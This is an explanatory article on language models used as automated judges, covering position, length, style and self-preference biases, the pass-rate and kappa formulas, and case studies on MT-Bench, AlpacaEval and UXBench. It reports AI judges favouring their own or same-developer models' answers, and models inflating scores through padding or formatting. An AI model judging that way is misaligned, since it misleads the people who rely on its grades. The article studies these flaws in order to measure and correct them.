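# Trust in automated AI grading and review: what biased judges do to benchmarks, leaderboards, exams and peer review

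## What an AI judge is and how its errors enter a score

An AI judge is a language model that scores work by people or other models, ranks it, or decides whether it passes. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers written requests with more text. Developers use AI judges mostly to compare chatbots, but the practice has spread to scientific publishing, where an AI review is a referee report written wholly or mainly by a language model.

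An automated grader is any program that assigns a grade without a person, such as an AI judge, an essay-scoring engine, or a set of software tests that a piece of code passes or fails. The usual standard for checking such a program is the human label, a person's verdict on the same item. An audit sample is the set of items that people grade again to check the program. Many automated verdicts are used in a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores.

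An AI judge's grade is a measurement, and it contains errors made by the judge. Some of these errors cancel out over many items. Others shift every result in the same direction, or shift one model's results more than another's, so the published score partly reflects the judge's bias.

### Why developers turned to AI judges

Many questions can be graded without a judge. A multiple-choice item has one right option, and a computer can run a program against tests. Older automatic measures of text, such as BLEU, compare an answer with a reference text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that such comparisons break down on open-ended tasks, where many different answers would be acceptable. For example, no answer key could cover every good way to explain to a student why her program fails.

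People can grade such answers, but slowly and expensively. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives order-of-magnitude estimates from earlier literature: a thousand verdicts take people several days and cost $1,000 or more, while an AI judge takes a few hours and costs $10 to $50. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an actual cost of $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts on single criteria, or a little over two cents each.

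The work also requires more verdicts than most human panels could give. One dataset in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has 650 questions with six candidate answers each. That makes 15 pairs per question and 9,750 in all, before any pair is repeated in the opposite order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges in five weeks. Human graders are imperfect too. When different annotators in the 2025 study judged the two orderings of a pair, their verdicts were far from consistent.

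### Three forms of verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. In pointwise scoring, it reads a single answer and gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical scoring prompt, which asks the judge to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to give its reasoning before the number. Some prompts add a reference answer, which helps when a question depends on facts the judge may not know.

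In grading by criteria, someone writes a list of requirements, the judge decides on each one separately, and a program adds up the results. For example, a summary of a medicine leaflet might have to state the dose, name the main side effect and add nothing that isn't in the leaflet. A similar method uses a rubric with a written description of each score level, typically 1 to 5. As *RubriX* (2026) describes it, the judge returns the level whose description fits best.

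The suitable form depends on the job. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) connects pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with jobs that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution. Comparing answers is easier than marking them, and human graders often agree more when they compare. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, because it produces a winner even when both are wrong.

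Absolute marks have a different weakness, since they depend on how generous the judge is. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash gave all three research systems higher average scores than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The two judges ranked the systems in the same order, but without a human check nobody can tell which judge's marks are more accurate.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is a pass rate, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts. When the judge compares pairs of answers, the equivalent is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the model's answer over an opponent's. A win rate depends on the opponents, so a model compared only with weak ones will look strong.

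The usual repair is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one number, its strength s, and sets

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose A beats B in 60% of their pairs and B beats C in 60% of theirs. Then A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, so A is 2.25 times as strong as C. The model predicts that A would beat C in 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%, of pairs, even if the two were never compared. With many competitors, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, and the leaderboard ranks the competitors by strength.

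The same formula can include the order in which the judge sees the answers. *DIAL* (2026) cites extensions of the model from the 1970s onward that do this. One simple version multiplies the strength of whichever answer comes first by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time instead of 50%.

The strengths are calculated only from which answers the judge picked, with no measure of quality as people see it, so any bias in those picks directly affects the ranking.

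### Noise and bias

When the same AI judge grades the same material twice, some verdicts will change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports on judges with every setting fixed and the temperature at zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. One judge still changed about 2.9% of its verdicts from run to run, but the same candidate won all ten runs. Error that varies between runs is noise, and averaging the runs reduces it.

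Judge bias is error that leans the same way each time, so more data does not remove it. In practice it gets mixed up with random error, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured both at once in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They gave each judge the same comparison twice, then a version with one irrelevant change, such as a fake citation in the worse answer. They measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed with the alteration minus the share that changed on repetition alone. If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 3%, the citation accounts for 9 percentage points.

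A judge can be consistent and still badly biased, as a program that always picked the first answer would be. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in two models already in wide use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs (a reliability of at least 0.95), but their choices between the first and second answer departed from an even split by more than ten percentage points.

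Zhou and colleagues use the word "bias" more narrowly, only for verdicts that shift with something irrelevant to the task. When a judge misses a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, they call that an error. The distinction matters for repairing a judge but matters less for a published score, because a judge that regularly misses the same kind of mistake inflates the score just as reliably as one that rewards nice formatting.

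### Four common biases

In their illustrations, Zhou and colleagues ask whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer correctly picks 0.9 and the other picks 0.11.

Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. For example, a judge may pick the correct answer when it comes first, but the wrong one when the order is reversed. The direction of the bias evidently depends as much on the task and the wording of the request as on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model usually favoured the second. Among 329 comparisons whose outcome depended on the order, it chose the second answer in both orders 273 times and the first in both orders 27 times.

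The size of the effect varies just as much. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order was swapped. Gemma was the least stable of four judge families, at 78.8%. Lukassen and colleagues, however, found that swapping the order hardly affected the 2026 judges in their sample. The standard precaution is to run every comparison in both orders.

Length bias means favouring longer answers whatever their quality. In one example, the judge prefers the wrong answer "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" to the short correct one. How serious the bias still appears depends on the test. Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with differences in length across existing answers and found every correlation below 0.011. Zhou and colleagues instead had a model rewrite the worse answer to make it longer, which turned 11.2% of correct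 verdicts wrong for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.0% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge can therefore show almost no length bias on ordinary answers and still be misled by deliberate padding.

Style bias means favouring formatting, fluency or a confident tone over content. For example, the wrong answer might come under a bold heading, "Analysis Summary", or open with "Undoubtedly". Attractive formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, about twice the share that extra length did. Lukassen and colleagues found a more extreme case in typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

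Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of models from the same developer. For example, a judge ranks its own answer first when judges from other developers rank it third. Counting how often a judge votes for itself is weak evidence of self-preference, because its answer may be the best one. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

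Self-preference does not appear in every study, so it should be tested for in each case. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in any of the three model families it examined after subtracting the human scores and the average lean of the other judges.

### The pass-rate formula

All of these biases can be put into one equation. It needs two numbers about the judge. Sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly good answers that the judge accepts. Specificity, q0, is the share of truly bad answers that the judge rejects. "Truly" here means according to the human labels. Let θ (theta) be the true rate, the share of a model's answers that are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then give the pass rate p that the judge will report on average:

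p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0)

The term θ·q1 is the share of answers that are good and that the judge accepts. The term (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) is the share that are bad but that the judge accepts anyway. A perfect judge has q1 = q0 = 1, so p equals θ. A judge that accepts everything has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so p is 100% regardless of how good the model's answers are.

Rearranging the terms makes the behaviour easier to see:

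p = (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ + (1 − q0)

The score is a linear function of the model's true accuracy. A model that is always wrong still scores 1 − q0, and each point of real improvement raises the score by only q1 + q0 − 1 points. If the judge's sensitivity (q1) is 0.9 and its specificity (q0) is 0.7, a model that is always wrong scores 30%, and a real improvement of ten points raises the score by six.

An imperfect judge can make a score too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on whether the true share of good answers is below or above (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), where q0 is the share of bad answers the judge correctly rejects and q1 is the share of good answers it correctly accepts. Below that threshold the reported score is too high, and above it the score is too low, because the judge then wrongly rejects more good answers than it wrongly accepts bad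 ones. For the judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, the threshold is 75%.

### The Singapore study

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, measured the sensitivity and specificity of 14 models as judges. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, item by item, as valid or invalid. Feedback counted as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of the six.

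Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the good feedback (their sensitivity), but they typically rejected less than 25% of the bad feedback (their specificity).

Put 96% and 25% into the formula and suppose that half of a model's answers are good:

p = 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.48 + 0.375 = 0.855

A model that is right half the time scores about 85.5%. A larger test reduces the ordinary margin of error from about 5 points either way with 200 answers to about half a point with 20,000, but the interval is still centered around 85.5% rather than 50%. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between models. Since q1 + q0 − 1 is only 0.21, a real gap of 20 points between two models shows up as about 4.

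The 50% is hypothetical. In the study, the experts found between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's feedback valid, and at such rates the judge's errors change the score only slightly, so that a true 92.5% comes out as 94.4%. A judge can therefore look accurate on a task that models mostly get right and then give badly misleading scores on a harder one, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

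Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the judges, with the highest specificity (53.5%) and the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). Its threshold is therefore about 74%, so it would give scores that are too low on feedback as good as this study's. In the study's largest single error, also an underestimate, one judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while experts found 92.8% valid.

Majority voting among several judges reduces noise, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. Here, a majority vote of the 14 judges had a specificity of just 19.2%, because they tended to miss the same things. About a quarter of the invalid items got past every one of them.

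One study of programming feedback can show only so much. Only about 7.5% of the labelled items, some 450, were invalid, so the specificity figures are based on far fewer items than the sensitivity figures. Nearly a tenth of the judges' verdicts were also missing or unusable before repair. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap between 96% and 25%.

### Cohen's kappa

The judges' poor record at finding faults went unnoticed because the usual check is raw agreement with people, which was high. When 92.5% of items are good, a judge that accepts 96% of the good ones (its sensitivity) and rejects only 25% of the bad ones (its specificity) still agrees with the experts on about 91% of items. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore team's own summary for general readers, describes this as rubber-stamping. A program that accepted every item without reading it would do slightly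 better, agreeing with the experts 92.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two graders that subtracts what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of items and agree on 85%. If they passed items at random at those rates, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Of every ten items that one grader fails, the other passes seven or eight. A program that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

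Norman and colleagues computed raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert human verdicts. Kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge, and they conclude that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the judge and the experts each chose either answer about half the time. Ties probably explain part of it, since the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie and the kappa presumably includes them.

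Kappa also depends on the share of good answers in the set being judged. A judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 has a kappa of 0.80 on a set in which half the answers are good, but 0.59 on a set in which nine tenths are good. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same judge.

### How a judge reverses a ranking

A judge that is equally lenient with two models can still show which is better. When its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, the straight line slopes upward, and the better model gets the higher score on average.

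An AI judge can rank models wrongly when its error rates differ from one model to another. Suppose model A answers correctly 60% of the time and model B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from either model. It rejects 70% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, because B's polished, confident style misleads it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, θ | 60% | 55% |
| Sensitivity, q1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
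| Specificity, q0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Good answers accepted | 54% | 49.5% |
| Bad answers accepted | 12% | 22.5% |
| Reported pass rate | 66% | 72% |

B scores six points higher than a model that is actually five points better. If the judge had rejected 70% of B's bad answers too, B would have scored 63% and the order would have been right. The two models tie when specificity on B falls to about 0.63, so a smaller drop than the one to 0.5 can also reverse the order.

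Length bias and self-preference can do the same damage, since each can make a judge more likely to pass bad answers from some models than from others. Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same whichever model wrote the answer, but they call this assumption strong and concede that the ability to detect a bad answer might depend on its author. Lee and colleagues compared raw AI verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that the raw verdicts can distort the ranking that the human votes produce.

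A check on overall agreement would not reveal the problem. Across equal numbers of answers from A and B, the judge in the table agrees with people 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. That is slightly higher than the kappa of 0.48 that corresponds to "85% agreement" on MT-Bench. Detecting the fault and correcting the two scores both require separate human labels for each model.

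## MT-Bench and AlpacaEval: the first rankings made by an AI judge

In June 2023 a public leaderboard began to show grades from a language model beside votes from people. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, listed chatbots' ratings based on 42,000 anonymous human votes and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It also added a new figure, the score that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave each chatbot's answers on a benchmark called MT-Bench.

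### GPT-4 as a stand-in for experts

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up, such as a request to revise the first answer. The judge can compare two models' answers or score each answer from 1 to 10.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using GPT-4 as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had no answer key for open-ended questions, so they compared AI verdicts with the choices of 58 experts on MT-Bench and thousands of Chatbot Arena users. Strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

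The argument for using GPT-4 as a judge is that if it agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would, about four times in five, then replacing the second expert with GPT-4 loses nothing by that measure and saves a lot of money. But raw agreement doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favor one kind of answer.

Zheng and colleagues popularized AI judges and raised the main objections to them in the same paper. They reported position bias, length bias (which they called verbosity bias), self-preference (self-enhancement bias) and a limited ability to reason, and they proposed remedies.

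### How AlpacaEval removed length

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of one fixed reference model and reports a win rate. Its second version has 805 instructions and uses a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference. AlpacaEval's developers checked the method against 20,000 human annotations, but a model's developer could still raise its win rate by making its answers longer, a serious flaw described in an appendix to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training methods.

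Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, responded with a statistical correction. It uses logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. In simplified form, the prediction is

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(a + b·L + c)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The term a stands for the model itself, L for the difference in length between its answer and the reference answer, and c for the particular instruction. The correction then works as follows:

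1. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference answer on every instruction.
2. The regression estimates how much of the pattern in those verdicts goes with the model, the length difference and the instruction.
3. The length difference is set to zero, and the formula gives the probability that the model would have won with an answer as long as the reference.
4. The average of these probabilities over all instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

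Suppose a = 0.2, the length term adds 0.6 and c = 0 on a typical instruction. The model's predicted win rate is then σ(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the apparent lead over the reference came from longer answers.

According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The shortfall from 1, which is proportional to the sum of the squared differences in rank, fell from 0.07 to 0.02, or by about 70%.

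The correction doesn't change any individual verdict, and it may remove some credit that a model deserves. If a model's longer answers are better because they cover more, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. The higher correlation with human votes suggests that the regression removed more bias than merit, at least across the models on the leaderboard at the time.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* applied two simple length adjustments of its own, with different effects on two comparisons. On raw win rates, all three judges with complete AlpacaEval results ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. After adjustment, the order depended on the judge and the method. The same judges also preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, and that preference held under both adjustments even though Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers.

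Longer answers could score higher without being better, and a 2024 study obtained high win rates even from a system that ignored the question.

### Agreement with people, measured again

The 2023 figure of "over 80%" has held up. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges agreed with the MT-Bench experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs the experts had not called a tie. The judges' kappas were much lower, as the previous section noted. Norman and colleagues also tested the judges on JudgeBench, whose paired answers have objectively correct labels in areas such as mathematics and coding, and on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

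| Benchmark | Pairs | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

MT-Bench and JudgeBench use different kinds of labels, so their kappas don't show which benchmark is easier. The spread within each benchmark is more informative. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, which is almost no change over nearly two years of development. On JudgeBench, the same models scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

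A plausible reason is that MT-Bench's labels are expert preferences, and the experts often disagreed with each other. That disagreement means a judge that gets better at spotting mistakes can't agree with them much more closely. MT-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge handles questions with right answers. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

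These results come from judges that gave their verdicts with little or no reasoning first. Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted reasoning in several of the newer models to keep the comparison fair, so those models might do better in normal use, particularly on JudgeBench.

The treatment of ties also changes the headline agreement rate. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on 400 MT-Bench pairs and counted "tie" as a verdict that a judge could get right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 66.0% of pairs, against 82.9% in Norman's test, but its kappas in the two studies were close, at 0.455 and 0.447. For four of the five models, the two studies' kappas differ by less than 0.03, which is good evidence that the studies measured much the same thing despite the gap in raw agreement.

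### Estimating the biases inside MT-Bench

Agreement figures can't show how far a bias moves a ranking. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, tried to measure this by adding the judge's biases to the Bradley-Terry model. Their main formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

Here θ is a model's ability on a logarithmic scale. With only the two θ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The term γ is the advantage of being shown first, and λ is any extra favour the judge shows a model, such as one from its own developer. The analysis also included a term for length and combined the pairwise verdicts with MT-Bench's single-answer scores.

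The estimates are easier to read as win rates between two equally good answers:

| Effect | Estimate | Meaning for two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | The first answer wins about 46% of the time |
| Length | +0.163 | An answer longer by one standard deviation wins about 54% |
| Same developer as the judge | +0.411 | The favoured model wins about 60% |

The length estimate is the most secure of the three. Its 95% interval runs from 0.058 to 0.268, entirely above zero.

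The interval given for position is −0.253 to +0.076. This includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no position bias, although Katoch and colleagues treat the effect as confirmed. The most likely explanation is that the upper end is missing a minus sign. The length estimate lies exactly in the middle of its interval, and the position estimate of −0.165 would lie in the middle of its own if the upper end were −0.076. The effect would then be significant, but the published numbers need correcting before anyone relies on them.

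The same-developer effect is the largest and the least certain. It has no uncertainty interval, and if GPT-4 is the only judge, the formula cannot easily distinguish favouritism from ability, which is the usual difficulty in measuring self-preference. Doing so requires other judges or an additional assumption. Katoch and colleagues describe the pairwise data as GPT-4's verdicts, but they also report variation between judges without naming the others.

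Correcting for the biases changed the models' estimated abilities enough to reorder some of them. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of models in ten changed order. Part of the shift came from the order in which answers were shown. Claude v1's answer appeared second far more often than first, so a preference for the second answer helped it. The same preference hurt Llama 13B, whose answer appeared first far more often than second.

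According to the caption of the chart that shows the changes, models from the judge's own developer moved up the most after correction, although removing favouritism should move them down. The caption may be wrong, or the other corrections may outweigh this one, but the paper offers no explanation. Katoch and colleagues also did not check whether the corrected ranking matches human opinion better than the original, whereas the developers of AlpacaEval's length correction did check this for theirs.

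### Position, length and style

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, nearly twice that of GPT-4o.

Qwen 3 8B, one of the two consistent but biased judges mentioned earlier, also had the highest reliability on repeated runs, at 0.992. Repeated runs keep the answers in the same order, so favouring one position counts as consistency.

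The exact size of Qwen's bias is less clear. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win about 59% of the time, whereas a bias of 0.192 implies 69%. Ties may account for the difference, since they reduce the first answer's share of wins even when the judge has no preference for the second.

Soumik's results look very different. His bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no preference. He built pairs that should end in a tie and found these scores for the five judges under a plain prompt:

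- Position bias was no larger than 0.04 for any of them.
- Length bias ranged from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers, to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B.
- Style bias, here a preference for text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All five models were also among Norman's 21, so the choice of judges can't explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias of 0.125 in Norman's test. If there were no ties, that would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale, at least six times what he found.

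The test material probably explains most of this. Soumik measured position bias with two identical answers, which a judge can recognize as identical and call a tie, hiding any preference for one position. Norman and colleagues used real answers from different models, where the judge has to weigh different strengths and order can decide a close comparison. Soumik's own results support this explanation. When he swapped the order of real MT-Bench answers and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ties rose from 4% to 13%.

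Length shows the opposite pattern, with almost no effect in Norman's data and a large one for three of Soumik's judges. Norman's figures come from existing answers, whereas Soumik, like Zhou and colleagues, padded answers deliberately. He had a model expand a short answer to nearly three times its length without adding new facts. The two versions therefore differ almost only in length, but the test is unlike ordinary use. The judges also responded to content. When he cut a good answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

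The style result can't be compared with Norman's or Katoch's study, since neither measured formatting. The score of 0.76 shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always favours formatting when two answers have identical content. How much formatting changes a leaderboard is still unknown, because the test didn't measure how often the judge prefers a formatted answer to a better one.

Formatting can also make a text easier to use, so Soumik asked two people to choose between the versions in 30 pairs. They preferred the formatted one 57% of the time, while four of the five judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. However, one of the two people was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the formatted answer in mathematics but had no preference in creative writing.

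So style bias hasn't necessarily replaced position bias as the main problem. To find out, someone would have to vary the position, length and formatting of the same real answers and measure how many places each model moves in the ranking.

### Running the same judge again

Noise can also disturb a ranking. In its main experiment, *Pinned and Still Unstable* had four judges each grade the same answers from ten models ten times, again at temperature zero. The experiment used MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not complete AlpacaEval 2.

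The judges differed greatly in stability. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard and 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in between, at about 5% on both benchmarks. Its verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only 13.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but on those, two runs differed about 39% of the time. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service could have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again.

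Much of this cancelled out in the rankings. Gemini's top one, top three and top five contained the same models in every run on the two pairwise benchmarks, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Models with similar win rates could still swap places. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%, but their order was reversed in four of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

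A judge that varied less from run to run would not make these rankings much more precise. With Gemini as the judge, the order was statistically uncertain for six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ten-model Arena-Hard ranking, and for four of the nine in AlpacaEval's. A simulation that removed the judge's run-to-run variation left just as many pairs uncertain on each benchmark, because a different sample of questions could still have reversed their order. More questions would reduce this uncertainty but not the judge's bias.

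MT-Bench scores, like other absolute marks, depend on how generous the judge is. The ten models' answers averaged 7.64 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 9.58 leaves hardly any room to tell good models apart. Comparing scores from different papers also tells you little unless the papers used the same judge.

### Can a better prompt remove the bias?

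Another approach is to change how the judge reaches its verdicts, rather than correct them for length afterward. Soumik compared nine methods, including the plain prompt. One method runs each comparison with the answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. Others ask the judge to reason step by step, give it a rubric with five criteria, or take a majority vote over several runs. A combined method asks for reasoning and rubric scores in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

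He tested them on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
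| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined method clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably Llama. Soumik emphasises that Flash then had the highest agreement of all, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost per verdict. Flash does cost that much less, but its lead of 1.5 points is well within the margin of error.

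On LLMBar, the same method lowered Llama's score by 13 points, probably because it turns conflicting verdicts into ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time under the plain prompt, so extra ties on MT-Bench often matched the human label. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie there is a mistake. Swapping the order alone also lowered all five judges' scores on LLMBar, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning alone was safer, and it raised Claude's score from 74% to 87%.

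Higher agreement with people did not always mean less bias. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain in agreement on MT-Bench, 11.5 points, but Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its mild preference for shorter answers became a mild preference for longer ones. Reasoning alone raised agreement by only 7.2 points but cut the style bias to 0.49.

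## UXBench: when the ranking depends on which model judges

Position, length and formatting change a judge's verdicts on particular answers, but replacing the judge can reverse the result of a whole comparison. On UXBench, a benchmark of how well chatbots satisfy their users, one judge model gave GPT-5.1 about 81% of the wins against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while another gave Gemini about 84%.

### What UXBench measures

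*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,400 test cases drawn from more than 70,000 logged conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Most of the team works at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that develops its own models. The labels come from users' "like" and "dislike" clicks and, because dislikes are rare (65 in 40,000 sampled conversations), also from signs of dissatisfaction such as repeating a question or complaining.

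The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a judge reads 2,000 answers and predicts whether each user was satisfied. In the second, models write new answers to 4,900 requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. In the third, they reply to 500 complaints. No user saw the new answers, so the second and third tasks depend entirely on an AI judge.

The first task shows how far to trust such a judge. The figures below treat the users' reactions as the truth.

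| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| The team's own trained judge | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models the team tested were better at accepting good answers than at rejecting bad ones, as in the Singapore study. The task is hard for people too. Three experts, who each saw just 50 cases, guessed the user's reaction correctly only 66% to 74% of the time.

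### Different judges, different winners

For the second task, Hong and colleagues had several judges pass or fail the new answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed between 91.5% and 97.3% of the answers from each of 18 models. Most of this follows from the pass-rate formula. Gemini has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 21.2%, so it would still give a model that is always wrong a score of about 79%, which leaves little room to separate good models from bad ones.

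GPT-5.2 was much stricter, but not with its own family. The table averages the pass rates of three GPT models and four Gemini models.

| Judge | GPT models | Gemini models | GPT lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.4% | 42.8% | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 82.9% | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 95.7% | −0.5 |
| The team's own trained judge | 36.4% | 49.2% | −12.8 |

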